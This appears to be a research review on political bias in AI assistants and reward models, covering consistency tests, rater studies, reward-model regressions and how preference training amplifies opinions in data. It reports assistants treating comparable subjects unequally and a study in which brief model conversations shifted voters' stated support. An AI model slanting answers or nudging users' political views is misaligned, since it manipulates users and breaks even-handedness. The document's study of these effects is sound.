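Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, look for bias that shows only when a model's answers are compared. They use 50 pairs of subjects with similar roles on opposite political sides, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan, and ask the model to argue for and against each subject. In one example, GPT-5.5 declined to make a blanket attack on Islam and instead criticized particular laws and movements, with reminders that Muslims are diverse. When asked to do the same for Christianity, it gave a long list of charges against the religion itself.

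A judge model scores each pair for sentiment consistency, or how similar the rhetoric and framing are on both sides, and scores every answer for helpfulness. The researchers also ran Anthropic's public set of paired requests on newer models, so the measures can be compared.

| Model | Even-handedness (Anthropic's pairs) | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
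| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82% | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 98% | 61.5% | 95.1% |

Gemini and GPT-5.5 look almost perfectly even-handed on one measure and quite uneven on another. This is possible because a model can write for both sides whenever asked but still hedge more for one side and moralise more at the other.

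Sentiment consistency averages scores on a three-point scale, with an intermediate score for slight asymmetry, so 38% does not mean that 62% of pairs were biased. It also doesn't measure direction, so it can't show that the asymmetry favours the left. Some asymmetry may be accurate, since Obama and Reagan did different things that invite different criticism. Helpfulness consistency is average helpfulness, so on an evenly spaced scale, a model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score 50%, the same as a model that half-helped both. GPT-5.5 was both the judge and one of the models judged, although Phan and colleagues report that other judges ranked the models in the same order.

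The last row of the table gives results for a model trained by reinforcement learning on about 1,000 prompts, with another model rewarding answers it judged balanced and helpful. The training used free-text answers, but the researchers also had the model choose between policy proposals before and after training. They report more centrist choices in the text but write in the caption to their results that the model stayed in the same range, so the effect on forced choices is unclear.

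Politically one-sided conversations can influence people. Phan and colleagues cite work by Potter and colleagues in which 18 language models favored Joe Biden over Donald Trump, and the preference was stronger after instruction tuning and RLHF. In an accompanying experiment with 935 voters, brief exchanges with a model reduced stated support for Trump among roughly 20% of his supporters.

### What readers from both sides notice

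Researchers can use human raters if they distrust model judges. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study by Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer in which more than 10,000 Americans rated the slant of open-ended answers. The answers came from 24 models and covered 30 political questions, such as whether to keep the death penalty. On 18 of the questions, readers perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. On average, readers perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models and the weakest, close to neutral, in Google's.

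Republicans saw more slant than Democrats did, as expected if readers judge answers relative to their own views. But a liberal reader has little motive to call a fair answer left-wing, so when both parties see a left slant, that is good evidence that the slant is in the text. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that in a later round, with models available by late summer 2025, Democrats still perceived a left slant in three of five major models. Readers rated Grok as the most left-leaning, although Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test of paired requests that autumn, so helping both sides write essays is evidently a different skill from answering a contested question evenly.

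Stray and colleagues measured people's approval of answers instead of the answers' slant. They took 200 prompts on 20 issues from Reddit posts, some neutral and some heated, and collected answers from five recent models. They also had GPT 5.4 write three more answers to each prompt: one for each side, and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each. The 7,434 American participants each responded to four issues. For each issue, they stated their own position, then rated one answer without knowing which model wrote it. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1, with participants grouped by their position on the issue, not by party.

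| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, ordinary answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, ordinary answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT 5.4, told to argue the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT 5.4, told to argue the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
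| GPT 5.4, told to balance both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The bottom row shows that both sides approved of the balanced answers almost equally, so the gap between them is unlikely to come from liberals liking AI more and rating every answer higher. That gap is 0.12 for GPT's ordinary answers and 0.28 when it deliberately argues the liberal side. By this measure, GPT's ordinary answers are a little over 40% of the way to open advocacy, and Claude's are about 20%.

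Grok's averages were nearly equal, but liberals preferred its answers on abortion and universal basic income, while conservatives preferred them on deportation and taxing the wealthy. The other models don't lean left on everything either. On school vouchers and the protection of hate speech, conservatives liked most of the ordinary answers more than liberals did.

Approval and perceived slant both measure readers' reactions, so an accurate answer can seem biased if it displeases one side. The studies reduce this problem by choosing questions about values, where people can agree on the facts and still disagree. Neither study included base models, so the liberal lean they found in finished assistants could have come from any stage of training.

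The approval figures allow a rough estimate of what such readers would reward if their ratings trained a model. Each side rates its own advocate only 0.06 higher than the balanced answer, but rates the opposing advocate 0.21 lower. The balanced answer therefore has the highest average approval unless more than about 78% of the raters are on one side. This estimate treats average approval as the reward, but in real preference training, raters may also favour an answer for its length, tone or apparent accuracy.

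## Do reward models favour one political side?

A reward model scores many answers that no rater has seen, so training on its scores can give the language model a political preference that no rater holds. Reward models are also easier to test than assistants, because they only produce a number for each text and can't decline a question or list arguments for both sides.

### Matched statements from left and right

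Fulay and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate TwinViews, a collection of 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair has a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that clean energy will bring jobs and a more sustainable future, and the right-leaning one is that clean energy subsidies distort the market and waste taxpayers' money.

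Three existing public reward models, all trained on standard preference data, scored every statement: a 3-billion-parameter model from the RAFT project, OpenAssistant's DeBERTa, and UltraRM-13b. All three gave left-leaning statements a higher reward on average. The gap, measured in standard deviations of the rewards, was wider in the larger models. But the models also differ in their training data and methods, so size may not be the reason.

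TwinViews is a model-written evaluation, so its labels and wording need checking. Two of the researchers read random samples of the statements and found none mislabelled. A small Gemma model classified all the statements, giving the left-leaning ones an average 81% probability of being liberal and the right-leaning ones an average 65% probability of being conservative. The right-leaning statements are therefore somewhat less distinct, which would probably narrow a gap in rewards rather than create one.

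Tone is a more serious problem. In the clean-energy pair, the left-leaning statement is hopeful and the right-leaning one is a complaint. In a pair on LGBTQ rights, one statement calls for equal protection and the other says that these rights undermine traditional values. A reward model that has learned to prefer friendly, harmless answers might choose the left-leaning statement in both pairs because of its tone. The paper reports that GPT-3.5 had instructions to keep each pair similar in style and length, but the prompt in the appendix contains no such instruction.

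The collection also includes some right-leaning statements written in a style more typical of the left, such as one that parents should be free to choose early education that fits their values. Comparing the rewards for these statements with those for harsher right-leaning ones would show how much of the gap is due to tone.

### What the regression shows about each topic

To find out where the gap was largest, Fulay and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the rewards. It includes a main effect of a statement's political side and a separate term for each topic. For any topic,

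average reward of right-leaning statements − average reward of left-leaning statements = main effect + topic term

For the three public reward models, the main effect is −0.516. The table adds some of the topic terms to this effect. A negative total means that left-leaning statements receive higher rewards.

| Topic | Topic term | Is the topic term significant? | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|
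| Climate change | −0.855 | Yes | −1.37 |
| Animal rights | −0.843 | Yes | −1.36 |
| Infrastructure | −0.566 | Yes | −1.08 |
| Gun control | −0.199 | No | −0.72 |
| Death penalty | +0.033 | No | −0.48 |
| Immigration | +0.167 | No | −0.35 |
| Taxation | +0.641 | Yes | +0.13 |

Right-leaning statements receive a higher reward than left-leaning ones only when the topic term is larger than 0.516, and taxation is the only topic where it is. The term for immigration is positive, but left-leaning statements on immigration still receive 0.35 more than right-leaning ones. The caption in the paper is therefore inaccurate when it describes positive terms as marking topics where conservative statements have the higher reward.

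The significance tests are just as easy to misread. They compare the gap on each topic with the gap on a reference topic, which the published table does not name. The main effect is the gap on that reference topic. A non-significant term for immigration means only that the gap on immigration may be the same as the gap on the reference topic, not that the reward models treat the two sides of the immigration debate equally.

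The published standard errors allow a rough test of the totals. Each topic term is the difference between that topic's gap and the reference topic's gap, which is the main effect. The term's variance is therefore approximately the sum of the two gaps' variances, and subtracting the main effect's variance leaves the variance of the topic's own gap. For immigration this gives a standard error of √(0.185² − 0.139²), or about 0.12. The total of −0.35 is almost three standard errors from zero, which is good evidence of a left lean. For taxation the standard error is also about 0.12, so the total of +0.13 is about one standard error from zero. The public reward models clearly treat taxation differently from the reference topic, but these figures don't establish that they favour the right on it.

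Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.35 corresponds to choosing the left-leaning statement about 59% of the time, and the gap of 1.37 on climate change corresponds to about 80%. These percentages are only illustrative because the regression pools three reward models. If their scores have different ranges, the model with the widest range has the most influence on the result.

### Reward models trained only on facts

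Preference data usually reflect several qualities, including helpfulness, harmlessness and truth. To isolate truth, Fulay and colleagues trained their own reward models to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones, without any human preference data. They started from three sizes of the base model Pythia and used four data sets: science questions, claims based on Wikipedia, questions designed to draw out falsehoods, and simple facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote.

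The reward model favoured left-leaning statements in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and data. The results are not independent, because they all involve the same family of base models and the same political statements. No human rater had compared answers for these models, so the lean is harder to attribute to raters' political opinions.

The researchers used a keyword search and then manual labelling to look for political content in the factual data. They found it in about 2% of one data set and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before training. GPT-3.5 also found little political content in samples of 1,000 examples from each set. Most of what the search found had no partisan slant, although one science question gave human actions as the main cause of recent global warming.

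They also checked whether differences in style could explain the lean. If both false statements and right-leaning statements contain "not" more often, a reward model could learn to penalise the word and appear to have a political view. They trained a simple classifier that uses only sequences of up to three words. On the machine-written facts, it showed the same political pattern as the reward models, so style may explain the lean there. On the other three data sets, its results had no clear relation to those of the reward models. But such a classifier can miss the tone of a whole sentence, so the check rules out only simple differences in style.

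The differences between topics suggest that left-leaning statements don't earn higher rewards simply because they contain more true claims. If they did, one would expect a wide gap on climate change, where the political dispute is partly about scientific facts. In the regression for these reward models, left-leaning statements earn only 0.07 more on climate change, compared with 0.23 more on labour unions. Right-leaning statements earn 0.15 more on the death penalty and 0.03 more on taxation. (These rewards are on a different scale from those of the public models, so the sizes of the gaps can't be compared between the two.) A preference for true statements is unlikely to explain the gap on the death penalty, because whether the state should execute murderers is mainly a question of values.

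Fulay and colleagues do not settle the cause of the left lean, but suggest that the base models may have learned during pretraining which issues are politically charged. Training the same reward models to prefer the false answers, a control the paper does not include, would help to test this. If learning to prefer truth produces the left lean, reversing the labels should push the rewards to the right. If the rewards still lean left, the lean more likely comes from the base model.

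### A different picture from survey questions

Elle tested seven public reward models on 493 of the Pew survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used with language models. Each reward model received a question with its list of possible answers and scored each answer separately. Elle then converted the scores into probabilities and compared them with the answers of 60 groups of Americans, using the same kind of distance measure as Santurkar and colleagues.

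On average, the reward models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. This is surprising given the TwinViews results and the finding that OpenAI's trained models best matched liberal, educated and wealthy people.

The two studies of reward models have only one model in common, UltraRM-13b. Both tested a version of OpenAssistant's DeBERTa, but Fulay and colleagues used the large version and Elle used the smaller "base" version. Elle's main conclusion is about an average over seven models, most of which Fulay and colleagues did not test.

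A reward model that matches the views of Southerners or people who left school early doesn't necessarily favour the right, because the survey covers science and personal relationships as well as politics. The model could agree with Southerners on religion or family life and still prefer left-leaning statements about the climate. Elle's results for political groups don't show a preference for the right either. People who identified neither with a main party nor as independents were among the best matches, and people with more extreme ideologies, on either side, generally ranked lower.

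The seven models' rankings of the groups are also less similar for region and education, the two traits in the headline result, than they are overall. The average correlation between rankings was 0.67 overall, 0.91 for income and 0.83 for political party, but only 0.45 for region and 0.42 for education.

The distance score may explain part of the pattern. If a reward model gives all the answers to a question similar scores, converting those scores to probabilities produces an almost even split, which is closest to whichever group is most divided. Suppose one group divides 40/30/20/10 over four ordered answers and another divides 30/30/20/20. A model that favours no answer, putting 25% on each, scores 0.83 with the first group and 0.93 with the second.

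People with extreme ideologies probably agree with one another more than other people do, which would explain their low ranks. OpenAI's davinci, a base model with almost no overall lean, likewise matched moderates better than liberals or conservatives. Calculating how well a perfectly even split of answers matches each of the 60 groups would test this explanation. If the resulting order resembles the reward models' order, the survey result is weak evidence about the reward models' opinions.

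Elle used one question format throughout. The ranking of the answers did not change significantly across many variants of a single question, about whether robots will take over the respondent's work. But one question about automation is weak evidence that rankings would be as stable for questions about abortion.

A reward model can lean left on one test without showing progressive preferences on another. UltraRM had the widest left-leaning gap of the three models tested on TwinViews. But when Elle had reward models choose between stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and unrelated completions of a sentence, UltraRM consistently preferred the stereotyped ones. A stereotype is often also the most predictable ending, so this may reflect a preference for likely text rather than for prejudice.

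### Values that come with the base model

If the left lean wasn't in the factual data, it may have come from the base model. Christian and colleagues tested whether reward models differ depending on the language model they were built from. They took ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma, and asked them 54 variants of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then recorded how each model ranked words from lists that psychologists use to study values.

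Reward models built on Llama ranked words about agency (individual goals), such as "freedom" and "success", higher than those built on Gemma did, and ranked words about communion (relationships with others), such as "love" and "family", lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, as expected if the models respond to the question's meaning. The difference was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. Even for the Llama group, communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring answers.

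Differences in preference data can't fully explain this. A Llama and a Gemma reward model trained by the same developer on the same data still favoured variants of "Freedom" and "Love" respectively. Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the probabilities the underlying language models gave these words, both before and after instruction training.

They then trained reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma with the same data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference narrowed during roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 training steps and then stopped narrowing. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data reduced the remaining difference, but largely overcoming it took about 100,000 pairs.

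That number does not hold for every model. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma did, and it still differed from the other two with the largest amount of data. Two published reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers used a method that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its preferences.

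None of these are political measures. "Freedom", for example, appears in arguments for both gun rights and abortion rights. A second word list, based on moral foundations theory, is closer to politics, because the theory associates care and fairness particularly with liberals and gives loyalty, authority and sanctity a larger role among conservatives. On questions about the best thing, the Llama group ranked words about fairness and authority higher than the Gemma group did, and the Gemma group ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher, so each group favoured a mixture of the two sides' values. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group also ranked the words higher when the question asked for the worst thing, so these differences may reflect a preference for certain words rather than for what they stand for.

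The study still matters for the claim about human feedback, because a reward model's preference may come from the text that its base model learned to predict. Training on its scores would then pass on a preference that raters never asked for. This could make a language model more opinionated even if the raters had no political preference. Suppose a reward model starts from the same base model as the assistant and gives higher rewards to answers to which this base model already assigned higher probability. If the scaled reward equals the logarithm of an answer's original probability, the tilting formula squares the odds. Odds of 60 to 40 become 36 to 16, so the probability of the favoured answer rises from 60% to 69%.

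Nobody has shown that political rewards follow base probabilities this closely. A simple test would compare the probabilities each Pythia base model gives to the TwinViews statements with the rewards those statements receive after the model is trained on facts.

### Does a biased reward change the trained model?

A political preference in a reward model is a problem for users only if it changes what the assistant writes. To show that it does, researchers would need to take a reward model built from ordinary human judgements, measure its political lean, predict the shift it would cause, train a language model on its scores and compare the result with the prediction. They would also need a control that removed only the political lean from the reward. Fulay and colleagues, Elle, and Christian and colleagues all stop before training a language model on the scores.

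*PoliTune* (2024) deliberately added political preferences to Llama 3 8B by training it with DPO on data that favoured either left-leaning or right-leaning answers. The model moved in the intended direction on the Political Compass Test and in GPT-4's ratings of its answers. Like the earlier ZYN experiment with rewards for answers about guns, this shows that preference training can change political answers when the preference is explicit. It doesn't show whether ordinary reward models favour one side.

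Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative experiment on this point in *From Constitutions to Control*. They replaced the usual reward model with a weighted sum of separate scores, so they could change one preference without changing the others. They derived the scored behaviours from Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave. Two of the scores measure how fully an answer develops liberal arguments and how fully it develops conservative ones.

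The researchers raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones by the same amount, or did the reverse. For each of 1,000 political questions, they used the altered reward to select the highest-scoring answer from a fixed set of candidates. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B to imitate the selected answers, and used a separate model to judge whether liberals or conservatives would view each new answer more favourably.

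All three models moved steadily to the right as the weight on conservative arguments increased. They also moved on seven subjects that the training questions had left out, including abortion, guns and religion. The range from the most liberal to the most conservative version was similar to the range among existing models from different companies, and Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of that range. The questions, candidates and training procedure stayed the same, so the change in reward must have caused most of the difference, although each setting had only one training run.

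This is strong evidence that a political lean in a reward can spread to subjects outside the training data. It is weaker evidence about ordinary reward models, because the added incentive could be very large. At the strongest finite setting, one extra point for conservative argument added 1.5 standard deviations of the original reward. The candidate answers also came from prompts that asked for different political positions. An assistant in ordinary RLHF is rewarded only for answers it writes, so if it almost never writes a conservative one, a preference for such answers has little effect. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that training on new answers from the model itself could give different results.

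Their experiment also bears on whether a left lean is a by-product of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that these aims rest on moral assumptions that correlate strongly with left-leaning principles. If so, raters could produce a left-leaning reward model just by preferring considerate answers. The large gaps on animal rights and climate change fit this argument, since left-leaning statements on both subjects often call for preventing harm.

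Gaebler and colleagues found that when they increased the reward for helpfulness, some models also gave more liberal answers, most clearly Gemma when the reward otherwise strongly favoured conservative arguments. But the experiment also suggests that this lean is not inevitable. The researchers kept the weights on the other behaviours fixed and still moved the models across a wide political range, so a developer could offset the lean without giving up those behaviours altogether.

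The same paper traces a gender bias, rather than a political one, from the preference data through the reward model to the finished language model. The task was to recommend one of two jobs to a person. Women held at least 90% of positions in one job and at most 10% in the other. The researchers altered the preference data so that a growing share of the judgements favoured the stereotypical job. They trained five conventional reward models on these data, had each select answers, and fine-tuned language models on those answers.

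A larger share of the finished models' recommendations were stereotypical as the bias in the data increased. The same happened when the models recommended films, which was not part of their training. A conventional reward model can therefore learn a bias from judgements and pass it on to another subject. The bias was again artificial, and at the highest setting every judgement in the data favoured the stereotype.

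One of the five reward models was the same large DeBERTa model that had favoured left-leaning statements in TwinViews. Gaebler and colleagues had also scored 1,800 answers to political questions with the original versions of these models to compare their rankings. Most of the materials for the missing political experiment are therefore already available. Someone could use each original reward model to select answers to the political training questions, fine-tune a language model on the selections, and check whether the reward models with the widest left-right gaps produce the largest shifts.

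Such an experiment would have to include balanced answers among the candidates, which TwinViews does not. Suppose a model gives a left-leaning answer 40% of the time, a right-leaning answer 20% of the time and a balanced answer 40% of the time. Suppose also that the scaled reward is 0 for the right-leaning answer, 0.35 for the left-leaning one and 2 for the balanced one. The tilting formula gives these results:

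| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning answer | 40% | 15% |
| Right-leaning answer | 20% | 5% |
| Balanced answer | 40% | 79% |
| Left-leaning share if the model must pick a side | 67% | 74% |

After training, this model would take sides far less often in ordinary conversation but look more left-wing on a forced-choice test. The same reward would produce both changes, so the difference in reward between left-leaning and right-leaning statements is not enough to predict how opinionated an assistant will become.

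## Does training exaggerate the opinions in its data?

In theory, preference training can make a model almost always give an answer that only a slight majority of raters prefer. Testing this on real models requires training data with a known mix of opinions, which Yang Liu and colleagues built for *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*.

### Eleven mixtures and five training sequences

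They took the Pew survey questions used by Santurkar and colleagues and compared the answers of two groups at a time: Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who have at most a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They kept only questions where the two groups' most common answers were on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint, which left 200 for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They used half of these questions for training, in 25 wordings each, and the other half only for testing.

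The share of Democrats' answers in the training sets ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, with Republicans' answers making up the rest. In a 60% Democratic mixture, the model learns to give or prefer the Democrats' answer in 60% of the examples and the Republicans' answer in the other 40%.

The researchers trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) in five sequences: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by DPO and GRPO in either order. SFT always came first because the base models could not answer in the required format and chose the first option almost every time. In the main experiment, only the last stage used the mixture being tested, and earlier stages used a balanced one.

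Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. Here the model wrote eight answers, and the program drew one group's answer as the target, with probabilities set by the mixture. An answer received a reward between 0.7 and 1 if it chose the target option and 0 if it did not. The algorithm subtracts the average reward of the eight answers from each reward, divides by their standard deviation, and makes answers with a positive result more probable. If six answers receive 1 and two receive 0, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the six score +0.58 each and the two score −1.73 each. If all eight choose the same option, the model learns almost nothing about which option to choose.

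To score a trained model, Liu and colleagues took its most probable answer to each question and counted how often it matched each group's:

agreement score = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

Suppose the training data are 70% Democratic, and the model gives the Democrats' answer to 81 of 100 questions, the Republicans' answer to 9 and some other answer to 10. Its agreement score is 81/90, or 0.90. The amplification score measures how much more lopsided the model is than its data, which here is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. The amplification score would also be 0.20 if the data were 30% Democratic and the agreement score were 0.10. A negative score means that the model is less lopsided than its data.

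### Which sequences exaggerated most

The table gives amplification in percentage points, averaged over the three models, the three pairs of groups and all the mixtures except 0%, 50% and 100%.

| Training sequence | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

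Every sequence exaggerated the imbalance on the questions covered in training, and the two that ended in GRPO did so least. For example, Llama reached a Democratic agreement score of 0.72 after SFT on a 60% Democratic mixture, but with DPO and then GRPO, it took an 80% mixture to reach 0.74.

On questions outside the training data, answers still moved towards the larger group, but less than proportionally. The agreement score followed the mixture between about 30% and 70%, then levelled off. An assistant trained on opinions about a few hundred questions would therefore show some of the same lean on other subjects, but would not exaggerate it.

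When the models reasoned before answering, they still learned the data's lean, and their agreement scores stayed close to the proportions in the data. But each answer became firmer. After writing out its reasoning, a model put nearly all its probability on one option, even when the training mixture was balanced.

Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO exaggerates less because it depends on differences among the model's own answers. Training with DPO first makes those answers more alike, which leaves GRPO little to compare. DPO learns from fixed pairs and works equally well after GRPO. If they are right, the low scores after GRPO reflect weak training. A model that always gives the more common answer earns the highest average reward in this experiment, so GRPO would exaggerate a 60–40 mixture to 100–0 if it ran to completion.

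### How much of the exaggeration comes from the score

The agreement score counts only the most probable answer. Suppose SFT on a 60% Democratic mixture works perfectly, and the model gives the Democrats' answer a probability of 60% on every question. That answer is always the most probable, so the model scores 1.00 even though its probabilities match the data exactly. The high amplification after SFT may therefore result from how the score is calculated.

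When the researchers repeated the analysis with the models' full probabilities, amplification fell, most of all for SFT, but remained positive on average. This second score has a similar weakness because it compares the model with the survey groups' own answers, which are often close together. If 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose an answer, a model that gives it 60% scores 1.00 again, even if the answer's share in its training data is also 60%. Comparing the model directly with its data would avoid the problem.

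There is a stronger reason to expect DPO to exaggerate opinions. The experiment set β to 10, in the notation of the tilting formula. A 60–40 split in preferences implies a reward advantage of about 0.405 for the majority's answer, so the ideal solution multiplies the odds of that answer by exp(4.05), or about 58. A model that began undecided would then choose it about 98% of the time.

The results for balanced data are the most relevant to the 2022 claim. The researchers measured confidence on a scale from 0, for an even spread over the options, to 1, for certainty. Confidence was below 0.25 after balanced SFT and rose to about 0.7 when balanced DPO followed, while agreement scores mostly stayed near 0.5. Preference training made the answers much more concentrated without giving the models a clear lean. Part of the increase may have come from single questions, where the data can be uneven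 even if the mixture is balanced overall. Twenty-five wordings can't split evenly, and even a 13–12 split would multiply the odds by about 2.2 at this setting.

A test with reordered options casts doubt on whether the models learned opinions at all. When the researchers reversed the order of the options but still numbered them from 1 upwards, more Democratic training data usually produced more Republican answers. The models had partly learned which number to choose, and a preference for a number would not appear in ordinary conversation.

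### Undoing a preference

In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues used SFT to give eleven copies of Llama different political leans, with Democratic agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99, then trained each copy again. A second round of SFT brought every copy to equal agreement with the two parties when the new mixture was between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO on balanced data left most of the existing lean in place. The copy trained only on Republican answers still leaned Republican after DPO with 60% Democratic preferences and became neutral at 70%.

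The methods' training objectives explain the difference. SFT trains a model to match the proportions in the data, regardless of how it answered before. DPO changes the odds relative to the starting model, and evenly split preferences imply equal rewards, which leave those odds unchanged. If a model gives the Democratic answer 1% of the time, the ideal DPO solution raises this to 37% with a 60% Democratic mixture and to 98% with a 70% Democratic mixture. The turning point lies between these two mixtures, close to where it appeared in the experiment.

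GRPO can fail to change a model's opinions even when the data is completely one-sided. The fully Republican copy remained Republican after GRPO with 100% Democratic targets. GRPO can only reinforce answers that appear in its samples, and a model that gives the Democratic answer 1% of the time produces at least one such answer in only about 8% of sets of eight.

A model can also retain an earlier preference after later training reverses its answers. SFT had made some copies give Republican answers, and DPO had then made them give Democratic ones. When the researchers removed half of the DPO stage's change to the model, 94% of the Democratic answers turned back into Republican ones. When the second stage was another round of SFT instead of DPO, 38% turned back. A developer who balances only the preference data may therefore leave a political lean from SFT largely intact.

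### Ordinary preference data

These training data stated opinions outright, and in DPO the two answers in each pair always took opposite sides. Ordinary preference data are seldom like this. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) examined two popular collections, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and found that the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions and differed mainly in length, tone or style.

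One study tested small Llama and Qwen models throughout post-training with 550 open questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Most of the change came early in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and depended on the data. A Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, became 38 percentage points more neutral on immigration. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, became 15 points more supportive, though neither dataset was meant to teach political views.

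Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training on the two ordinary collections then changed little, but their figures for UltraFeedback support this less clearly. PPO is the algorithm commonly used in RLHF, and SimPO is a variant of DPO that does not use the starting model as a reference.

| Method | Change in neutral answers: abortion | Immigration | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −5 points | −10 points | −18 points |
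| DPO | −13 points | −12 points | −10 points |
| SimPO | −10 points | −17 points | −24 points |

In free text, the models gave fewer neutral answers in all nine cases, but the side they took depended on the training method. With PPO and SimPO, nearly all of the lost neutral answers were replaced by supportive ones. With DPO, they were split almost evenly between support and opposition on abortion, and were replaced mostly by opposition on the other two subjects. This fits one reading of the 2022 claim, that preference training makes answers firmer without pushing them in a fixed political direction. However, the evidence comes from a single collection, and an AI model supplied its ratings.

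The researchers also built 9,453 pairs of opposing answers to see what a clear political signal would do. When the preferred answers supported immigration, DPO raised the model's support by 53 points. PPO hardly moved it in either direction, so the shifts PPO produced on ordinary data are unlikely to come from a preference for one side's opinions. Something in the style of the preferred answers may have caused them.

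### Political content in real training data

Ceron and colleagues estimated how much political material real training data contain. They excluded collections of code and mathematics from the pre-training samples, then used two language models to label documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
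|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| OLMo 3, late pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2, pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3, SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3, DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The post-training data contain a smaller share of political documents than the pre-training data, but those documents are more one-sided. The real imbalance toward the left may be larger than measured, because the labelling models recognised only 59% of left-leaning articles in a test set of news articles, compared with 75% of right-leaning ones. A separate count based on the political leanings of news outlets also showed an imbalance toward the left in three of the pre-training collections.

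A political imbalance in the data affects SFT and DPO differently. In SFT, the model learns to imitate the documents, so a left-leaning example directly pushes the model left. In DPO, the model learns only from the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. If both lean left to the same degree, the pair adds to the count of left-leaning material but doesn't push the model in either direction. The ratio of 4.46 is therefore weak evidence that DPO moved OLMo 3 to the left.

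It is also unclear whether the exaggeration Liu and colleagues found would occur with such data. They still found it when they added up to five general questions for each opinion question, but OLMo 3's SFT data contain about 37 non-political documents for each political one.

Across eight policy areas, the models' stances correlated with those in their training data at 0.88 on average. But the stances in the different pre-training collections correlated with one another at 0.96. A model's stances might therefore match data it never saw almost as well, so the correlation is not enough to determine which data gave a model its views.

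Counting political documents can also miss other sources of a lean. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues had "teacher" models with opposite leans answer questions with no explicit political content, including arithmetic problems, then trained smaller "student" models on the answers. The students acquired a little of their teachers' lean. On questions covered in the teachers' training, students of opposite teachers differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points on average, compared with 63 points between the teachers. The effect is small, but post-training data often contain answers written by other models.

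### Who makes the judgements

Little is known about the people who compare answers for commercial models. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says they are typically crowd workers. OpenAI selected people who often agreed with one another, and their agreement rate was 76%. Anthropic's researchers reported a rate of 63%. Selecting for agreement could remove people with minority views, but these rates cover judgements of all kinds and don't measure agreement on politics separately.

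The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists who supplies the data as an open question and notes that companies keep this work private. Public data sets rarely include raters' demographic details, and without those details researchers can't test whether liberal raters produced a liberal reward model. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) describes PRISM, which links people's ratings to their demographic details, as an exception.

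Some recorded judgements may not express an opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without a settled view or form one on the spot. In two preference data sets, they found that inconsistent ratings were biased in a particular direction and so did not cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. A 55–45 split could come entirely from such ratings, and strong optimisation would still turn it into a firm answer.

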